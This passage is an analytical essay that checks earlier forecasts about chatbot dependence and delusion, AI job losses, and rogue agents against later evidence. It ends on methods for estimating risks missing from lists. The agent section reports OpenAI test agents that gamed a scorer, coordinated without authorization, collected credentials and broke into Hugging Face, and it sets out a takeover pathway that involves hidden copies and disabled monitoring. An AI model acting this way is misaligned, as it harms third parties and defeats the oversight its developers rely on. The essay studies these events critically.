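| Question | Emotional dependence | Delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm named in advance? | Yes, in 2021, and Weizenbaum had described the attachment decades earlier | Yes, in 2023 |
| Was its mechanism right? | Partly. Researchers foresaw misplaced trust and addictive products, but paid little attention to flattery | Partly. The 2023 editorial stressed the strangeness of talking to a machine, while most researchers now suspect agreement with the user |
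| Were its scale, victims and timing right? | Too vague to judge. Nobody said how many people would be affected, or when | The timing was good and the victims mostly right, though at least one patient had no known history of mental illness. The scale is still unknown |
| Did anyone act on the warning? | Late. OpenAI studied the problem but did not make it a standard release test until October 2025 | Late. OpenAI added a test at the same time, after reports of deaths |

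The verdict on delusions assumes that chatbots contribute to them. If chatbots only change what delusions are about, Østergaard predicted the cases but not their cause.

### Listed early, given little weight

Researchers' lists of AI risks had included dependence all along. The MIT risk repository has a heading for overreliance because Slattery and colleagues used a later version of Weidinger's taxonomy as their starting point. But Weidinger and colleagues had marked the risk as "anticipated", meaning it needed further analysis. In the 2025 Delphi study, experts still ranked it only 20th out of 24 for severity.

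The risk of delusion came closer to being overlooked. A psychiatrist raised it in an editorial in a psychiatry journal, where people who build chatbots were unlikely to see it. Dolan reports that the editorial had about 100 views a month until the spring of 2025, when news stories about real cases appeared and the number rose to more than 1,300.

One reason for the low priority is that companies designed their safety tests for a different kind of user. OpenAI says the tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. A lonely person who confides in a chatbot has no malicious intent and may be delighted with the answers.

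Flattery also improved the model's scores, because users who enjoy being praised give a thumbs-up even when the praise might harm them. Tufekci warns of a related problem, that companies will try to keep people talking. In April 2025, however, the immediate problem was that OpenAI had trained the model to win approval, not that it had sold advertisements or maximized the time users spent.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* notes that ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release. The removal may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but a test for mass manipulation might not have caught a model that was too nice to individuals.

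Another explanation from OpenAI is that far fewer people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. That may be true, and it would excuse the company for not treating the problem as urgent in 2024. It is a weaker excuse for not doing so in April 2025, when staff were already researching emotional reliance.

OpenAI's later test results suggest that testing for a harm makes a large difference to how well a model handles it. The company had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm. On a set of difficult conversations about those subjects, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time. On subjects that were not yet part of the standard tests, the rate was only 50% for emotional reliance and 27% for psychosis, mania and similar problems.

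By October, after OpenAI had worked on all three, the scores were 91%, 97% and 92%. The company wrote the tests and graded them automatically, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. The true improvement may therefore be smaller. But if OpenAI made most of the improvement in about two months, it could probably have made much of it before the first lawsuit.

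## Job loss: where the public and experts disagree most

People have expected machines to take their jobs for at least two centuries. In 2024, 64% of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Only 5% of the public expected more jobs, while 19% of the experts did. A third of the experts thought AI would make little difference. Of the ten areas of life Pew asked about, the two groups disagreed most about work and the economy.

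The public and experts disagreed less about particular occupations. In each group, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. A larger share of experts than of the public expected losses for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), but a smaller share expected them for teachers. Many experts must therefore expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, which the public seems to doubt.

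The experts also stand to lose less from AI. Pew Research Center found that 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. 25% of the experts were very or extremely concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56% of the public.

The public has since become more pessimistic. The share expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71% by June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. Pew asked only the public this time, so it isn't clear whether the gap with experts has widened. A May 2026 Verasight poll asked about a shorter period (*68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses*, 2026). In that poll, 68% agreed that such losses would come within ten years, but only 26% agreed strongly, and people tend to agree with statements in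 polls.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

A back-test compares an old forecast with what later happened. The most famous forecast about AI and jobs comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. In *The Future of Employment* (2013) they put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They reached the figure like this:

1. They took the US government's descriptions of 702 occupations.
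2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and marked each one as automatable or not.
3. They picked nine features that make work hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
4. They trained a statistical model on the 70 marked occupations and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702.
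5. They added up the jobs in occupations with a probability above 70%, which came to 47% of US employment.

The precise-looking total therefore depends on what a few researchers thought about 70 occupations in 2013.

Frey and Osborne suggested that machines might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two, but they also wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. Many people who quoted the 47% left out that qualification. The number has been a poor forecast of job losses. US payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is much harder to check as a claim about what machines could do, because a job that nobody has automated may still be automatable.

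Some of Frey and Osborne's estimates have held up better than others. They thought work that required creativity, social skill or delicate handling was safe, so they gave surgeons, schoolteachers and therapists very low probabilities of automation. But they also gave only about 4% to writers and application software developers, and 8% to graphic designers, while giving construction labourers 88%. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses a newer ranking, in which software developers are among the workers most exposed to generative AI and construction labourers are among the least. Frey and Osborne did better on routine office work. They put bank tellers, bookkeepers and receptionists above 95%, and all three still have relatively high exposure.

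In 2013 no computer could write a decent paragraph, so it was reasonable to treat originality as an obstacle to automation, but it was a mistake to assume that it would remain one. The newer rankings could fail in the same way because they also rely on judgements about what AI can do. In addition, a worker ranked as exposed to AI may never lose a job.

Inferring job losses from automatable tasks proved harder. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using a survey of what individual workers did, and put 9% of jobs at high risk. Two bookkeepers may do quite different work, and many people in "automatable" occupations also spend time dealing with customers or solving problems with colleagues. If software takes over half of a worker's tasks, the employer can dismiss the worker but also has other options.

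### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and both periods have now passed.

Demand for radiologists went up. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The same year, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places, and that radiologists' average income had risen 48% in a decade, to $520,000.

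Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a point about the images, because software can match specialists on some narrow tasks. But radiologists also choose which scans to do, talk to patients and advise other doctors. Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Doctors also ordered more scans, so faster reading didn't reduce radiologists' workload.

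This forecast named one occupation and a date, so it was specific enough to act on. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If training programmes had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals would have been missing several years' worth of new radiologists by the mid-2020s, when they were already struggling to fill posts.

### Where the 19% comes from

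In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Three months later, economists at Stanford University published evidence, which they have since updated, that young workers were already doing worse in the job market.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they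 had grown at the same rate as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022).

Part of the 19% gap comes from employment growth elsewhere, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. When a young person becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the gap widens because there is one fewer programmer and one more electrician. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 2%.

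Three findings suggest that AI is a cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

There are other reasons for caution. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may be best at the things people learn at university. A large national survey also found a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, while the payroll data showed 13. ADP's clients are larger than the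 average firm, and some young people may have found work at companies outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

Government records give some support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each US state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The records cover industries but not occupations, so researchers can't use them to distinguish young programmers from young receptionists at the same firm.

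### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler argue that economists have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues and are harder to supervise and teach remotely, so companies whose staff work from home have a reason to prefer people who already know the job.

They tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations that ranked high for AI exposure also tended to rank high for remote work (the correlation between the rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order). Analysed separately, high exposure to either one predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, relative to occupations with much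 lower exposure. When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked graduate unemployment to remote work, and that Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT existed.

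Brynjolfsson and colleagues address most of these points. Young people also did worse in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and office clerk. When the researchers applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They think the two studies' results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and they classed a hire as junior by the position and the person's work history, not by age.

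The early start of the decline is also weaker evidence against the AI explanation than it seems, because part of the fall before ChatGPT was a return to normal. In the payroll data, exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic, and by November 2022 they were back at roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations. The relative decline then continued for more than three years. A return to normal can't explain that, but remote work could, because many people kept working from home.

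Remote work and AI may both be causes. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine computer tasks, which made it easier for AI to take them over. If that is right, a model that divides the effect between remote work and AI will understate one of them. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody yet knows how much of the 19% it accounts for.

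The two explanations predict different things. If remote work is the main cause, young people's prospects should improve as companies call staff back to the office or learn to train young workers remotely. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing as more companies use it.

### No spike in graduate unemployment

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This result and the Stanford study's can both be true, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and instead takes a job in a shop or stays at university for another degree is not unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs that young people lost in the exposed ones.

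The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues against blaming AI on different grounds. Over the past three years, unemployment has risen for young workers without degrees as well as for graduates, although graduates are much more likely to have jobs exposed to AI. This is good evidence that something besides AI has weakened the market for young workers. It doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an exposure gap even in occupations where few workers have a degree.

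Rost and Stephany also summarize results from outside the United States. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen slightly more in exposed occupations, but the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements in 110 economies fell for exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT appeared, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. This counts against the idea that AI mainly threatens beginners, but is still consistent with AI reducing hiring.

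For their own study, from November 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer and asked them to imagine a long-term need for more capacity. Half considered standardized tasks, and the other half considered tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Managers therefore care about a junior employee's tasks as well as their level of seniority.

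The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all at entry level. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of those too. These answers are intentions about hypothetical vacancies, and managers may act differently when a real project falls behind.

### Why nobody has won the argument yet

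Pew asked respondents about the next 20 years, so their forecasts run until the mid-2040s. The payroll study covers less than four years after ChatGPT's release and found no widespread job losses in that time. Employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. These results fit the experts who expected little change, but they also fit a public that expects most of the losses later. Tufekci's doubt about mass unemployment has also held up so far, but it has been tested only over the same period.

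Some people may also be thinking of gross job losses and others of net losses. If AI eliminates ten million jobs by 2044 and creates nine million others, the gross loss is ten million and the net loss is one million. Someone who thinks about neighbours losing their jobs will call this a disaster, while an economist may call it a small change in total employment. If AI created eleven million jobs instead, "more jobs" would be the correct answer to Pew's question, even though ten million people would have lost their jobs.

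New jobs may also take longer than job losses to appear in the data. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation* (2026), another November paper, separates employment at existing firms from employment at firms founded later. A company can stop hiring this month, but the business that might have hired the same people may not exist yet. The main Stanford results follow only firms that were in the sample from the start, so they leave out jobs at new ones. The Stanford researchers got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not be typical of new businesses.

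The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so dismissals don't explain the gap. A fall in hiring is harder to see than layoffs. People who are laid off know it, and journalists can interview them, but when a company hires 50 graduates instead of 100, the other 50 never learn that they would have had a job there. This makes it easier for optimists to overlook real harm, and for rejected graduates to blame AI for what may be the effects of a weak economy.

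### What the four questions can settle so far

| Question | Fewer jobs overall | Fewer openings for young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm named in advance? | Yes, many times | Only partly. Amodei's warning came in 2025, about three years after junior hiring began to fall |
| Was its mechanism right? | Too early to say for the total. Frey and Osborne were right about routine office work but did not foresee software that writes and programs. Hinton confused a task with a job | Unsettled. AI, remote work and a weak market may each have contributed |
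| Were its scale, victims and timing right? | No for radiologists, and no for the 47% if it was a forecast of losses. Nobody can score the 20-year forecasts before the 2040s | The victims look right. Amodei's five years run until 2030, and the decline so far is much smaller than half |
| Did anyone act on the warning? | Mostly by measuring and debating it | Very little, and official layoff notices miss the harm |

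Rost and Stephany note that in early experiments with generative AI, some of the largest productivity gains went to less experienced workers. This gave people a reason to expect that AI would help beginners, but a firm whose juniors each get more done may need fewer of them.

Official monitoring can miss AI's effect on hiring. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its form for announcing mass layoffs whether automation was one of the reasons. A company that hires fewer graduates but lays no one off doesn't have to file the form.

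## AI agents that acted without authorization

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Fortune (2026) called the attack a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned for years that AI could threaten human existence. Alignment researchers' predictions can already be compared with a detailed record of events, unlike the long-range forecasts about jobs.

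### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless developers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

A program whose only goal is to win at chess can consider more moves if it has more computing power, and it can't win if somebody switches it off. A capable enough program would therefore have a reason to get more computers and stay switched on, although nobody told it to do either. These are instrumental subgoals, which help with almost any other goal.

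Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and his 2014 book made it widely known. He paired it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, people can't tell what final goals a very intelligent system will have, but they can guess some of what it will do to reach them. John Danaher, who explained the argument in a piece for the technology think tank IEET, thought instrumental convergence made such systems slightly more predictable.

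### Satisfying the measure instead of the intention

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described a more everyday problem called reward hacking. Developers have to give a system something to maximize, and the system may find a way to maximize it that defeats their purpose. The paper also warned of side effects, in which a system damages things that developers left out when they specified its task.

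A boat-racing video game from about the same time is a harmless example. Researchers wanted an AI system to win the race, but they rewarded it for points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course. Suppose a boat that races properly earns 100 points a minute. If three targets worth 10 points each reappear every ten seconds in one spot, a boat that circles there earns 180 points a minute, so training on points will favour circling. The real system learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

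Amodei and colleagues thought an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why so few people had studied the problem. They expected it to become more important as agents improved.

### What the sceptics said

Some critics thought intelligence itself would make AI safer. In 2008 Mark Waser called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning that highly capable systems would tend to behave ethically. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, disputed the idea that the kinds of AI systems that existed at the time would treat their goals as justifying any means. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosopher's draft, questions Bostrom's theory, pointing out that he advises humility about what a superintelligence would want but not about the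 means it would use.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, sceptics drew a new argument from chatbots. They said that language models have no goals and only predict the next word. They argued that in practice this means imitating people, so a model that imitates a nice person will be nice.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that this would not last. Companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they would train models on whether they succeeded, and the models would learn to pursue success. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027* and so has an interest in its being right. But the prediction was specific and came before the incidents of 2026.

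### What happened in 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, without all the safeguards it applies to its public products. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

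OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days. Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

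Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports said the agents were looking for the test answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce them. In their written reasoning, the agents predicted that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing. It also reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may have been impossible.

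The known damage was small. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* says the agents accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

Other developers had similar problems. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* reports that Anthropic admitted its models had broken into outside systems in three incidents, the earliest in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that Meta and British government researchers also disclosed that models had tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests.

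### How much of this anyone foresaw

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Amodei and colleagues had described reward hacking ten years earlier. They also correctly predicted that it would get worse. OpenAI says the hacks it sees have become more complex as models have improved.

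The boat is an imperfect match for the agents. It earned more points by circling, whereas the agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that they believed was the measure of success but that didn't exist. *AI 2027* fits the agents' behavior better than the 2016 paper does, because it predicted that training would leave models with a general tendency to pursue success, even where no reward followed.

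Omohundro's prediction was less accurate. OpenAI says some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group, which looks like acquiring resources. But there is little sign of self-protection. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks, and several that ended their runs early, so that the others could learn something. Perhaps they were protecting the group's project instead of themselves, but if the theory allows for both self-protection and self-sacrifice, it doesn't much help predict which will occur.

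The number of agents was the biggest surprise. Cotra has studied AI risk for years, yet she began the investigation thinking that a few agents had got out separately. Counts of published research showed that AI developers and experts listing AI risks had paid very little attention to systems that interact. One takeover scenario in the 2020 survey of specialists did involve many AI systems, but those systems seek influence over the world rather than a pass mark.

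People did recognize that AI companies' own tests could be dangerous, but mostly after the danger had begun to appear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report on agents inside AI companies. The report listed 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of these agents had left their test environments. METR had therefore published a relevant warning two months before the Hugging Face attack, based on observations of agents rather than the theories of 2008 and 2012.

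Nobody seems to have predicted the combination of a badly isolated test, tasks that may have been impossible and hundreds of cooperating agents. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, comes closest to claiming that someone did. She says in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that security researchers had warned for some time that an escaped agent might harm a third party.

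### A confirmed theory or an ordinary failure

Oli Buckley, another professor of cybersecurity, blames the people who designed the test for measuring success by whether the models reached an objective, relaxing the security controls and underestimating what the models could do. He compares the agents to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls the attack "a systems problem more than an alignment problem".

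OpenAI's own findings support them. The company monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

Haggstrom replies that Buckley's account of the events is accurate but his conclusion is misleading. In a thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and that system also has no agenda of its own. If "didn't go rogue" applies even to that system, the phrase is not reassuring.

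Another weakness of the dog comparison is that one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The text of a model's reasoning may not show what caused its actions, and critics such as Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, object to describing agents in human terms at all. Even so, the agent did produce the relevant objection before it went ahead with the attack.

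Some agents refused to take part in the attack. One wrote that it was "clearly unethical", and a few took steps to prevent the transfer of private data. These refusals count against the view that all capable systems will act as the others did. They also suggest that the sceptics were partly right about language models, which can pick up people's scruples from human writing. Task training evidently didn't erase those scruples in every case, but in hundreds of others they were too weak to stop the agent.

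A few people have suggested that the episode was a publicity stunt, but this is hard to believe because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and because outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI does benefit when people think its models are powerful, as Buckley points out.

The two main explanations of the attack are compatible, because one covers why the agents tried to break in and the other why they succeeded. Better isolation would have prevented this attack without changing what the models tended to do. The main disagreement is over how to prevent future attacks. ndurner's *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't* summarizes the optimistic view of the researcher Herbie Bradley, who notes that developers have already dealt with smaller versions of the problem, such as models that cheat on coding tests. He expects them to fix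 each new form as it appears.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thinks better infrastructure won't be enough as models improve, and that nobody knows how to train the behaviour away. Hobbhahn says companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to stop the behaviour and still haven't, although he told Scientific American that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable. The theorists therefore seem closer to the truth about the cause, and the engineers about the easiest way to have prevented this case.

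### What the attack says about extinction

Bradley argues that the agents showed none of the truly dangerous behaviour that Bostrom's theory predicts, because they followed the objective they were given and did not resist when OpenAI contained them. He is right that they did not resist, but they collected credentials, which is evidence of the resource acquisition that the theory also predicts. This was also only one episode, and a system that doesn't resist being shut down during a test might resist if it were more capable or had a longer task.

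Cotra is much more alarmed. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects the most capable agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company within six months. That might lead to a takeover if the agents then disabled the company's monitoring, recruited newer models and gained control of its research, while governments came to depend on the company's systems.

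Each of those steps needs its own evidence, and the attack provides some for only the first. Her 50% is also an impression, since nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over the world. Readers of her post asked why OpenAI couldn't run such tests on computers with no internet connection. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't help with agents that need internet access to do their jobs.

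Wijk and colleagues left open how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most for existential risk. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% before July has a reason to take loss of control more seriously, but the record is not enough to work out a new estimate. The attack does not refute *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommends the kind of monitoring that OpenAI failed to use, but it does show that a leading company can neglect such controls.

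### Scoring the predictions

| Question | Pursuing the measure | Instrumental subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm named in advance? | Yes, in 2016, though not as an attack on another company | Yes, in 2008 |
| Was its mechanism right? | Mostly. The agents pursued a check that they wrongly believed existed | Partly. Agents gathered access and credentials, but some gave up their own runs |
| Were its scale, victims and timing right? | The trend was right. Hardly anyone expected hundreds of agents to cooperate | Too early to say, since the theory is mainly about far more capable systems |
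| Did anyone act on the warning? | Partly. OpenAI had built monitoring for such behaviour but did not use it in these tests | Partly. Companies test for loss of control, but their plans against it are weak |

OpenAI also had its own warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the May incident was. Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

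## How to estimate what a list of risks leaves out

MIT's risk repository contains little about AI systems that interact with each other, and before July 2026 readers could not tell that this gap mattered more than others. The repository at least listed that risk. When no document mentions a risk, nothing in the documents shows that it is missing, so people have to estimate how much a list leaves out. They can ask experts how likely "something else" is, compare lists by different people, or search for harms in new ways. In the 1970s, psychologists used the example of a car that wouldn't start to test how well people judge the likelihood of "something else".

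### A car with half its faults missing

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a particular failure could happen into branches. Engineers use them to work out how a reactor or an aircraft could fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a large part of the tree is missing.

They asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

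Students who saw a shortened tree should have moved the share of the removed branches into "all other problems". The researchers could work out how large that category ought to be by adding up what the full-tree group had given to the removed branches and to "other". The results come from a later chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*, which also covers a repeat of the experiment with professional car mechanics:

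| Who answered | Branches removed | People | Share given to "other" | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. So a short list can make the listed risks look like a larger share of the danger while making the overall danger look smaller.

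Expertise seems to help people account for what a list leaves out, but not fully. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. But with the same branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

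The expected shares come from other people's guesses rather than garage records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on which branches they see, but it can't show which answers were closer to the truth. The students who saw the full tree may have assigned too large a share to mischief because it was listed.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, they may assign them to a branch that is still there, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results mainly supported the first explanation, with unclear categories also contributing.

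This gives reason to suspect that the specialists who gave 20% to "other" AI catastrophes in 2020 gave too little. The mechanics gave a similar share to "other" when their colleagues' answers implied more than twice as much. Nobody has a full tree of AI catastrophes, so the comparison suggests the direction of the error but not its size.

A survey team could measure how strongly the bias affects AI experts by repeating the experiment with them. Half would see a long list of risks, and the other half would see the same list with several entries removed. Both lists would include an "other" option. If the number for "other" were barely higher in the second group, readers would know to distrust a low number in that category. The experiment would be cheap, though it wouldn't reveal any new risks.

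### Estimating the total from the overlap

Researchers can estimate how much people have missed from the overlap between two searches, rather than by asking them. This method, called capture-recapture, began as a way of counting animals, according to *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). Software engineers adopted it to estimate how many defects remain in a document and decide whether to inspect it again.

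Suppose a biologist catches 40 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 30, and 20 of them have marks. Two-thirds of the second catch is marked, so the 40 fish she marked are probably about two-thirds of all the fish in the pond, which would make the total about 60.

With two teams looking for risks, the estimated total is:

n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of risks the first team finds, n2 the number the second finds, and m the number both find. If one team finds 40 risks, the other finds 30 and they share 20, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about ten are missing.

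When there are many lists, researchers can use the Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, which depends on how many risks are rare:

S + f1² / (2 × f2)

The estimated total number of risks, including those on no list, is S + f1² / (2 × f2), where S is the number of different risks across all the lists, f1 is the number that appear on exactly one list, and f2 is the number that appear on exactly two. If there are 50 different risks, of which 12 appear once and 9 appear twice, the estimate is 50 + 144 / 18 = 58.

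The idea is that if many risks have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all. Imagine that every risk is equally easy to find and turns up at random, an average of λ times across all the lists. Then:

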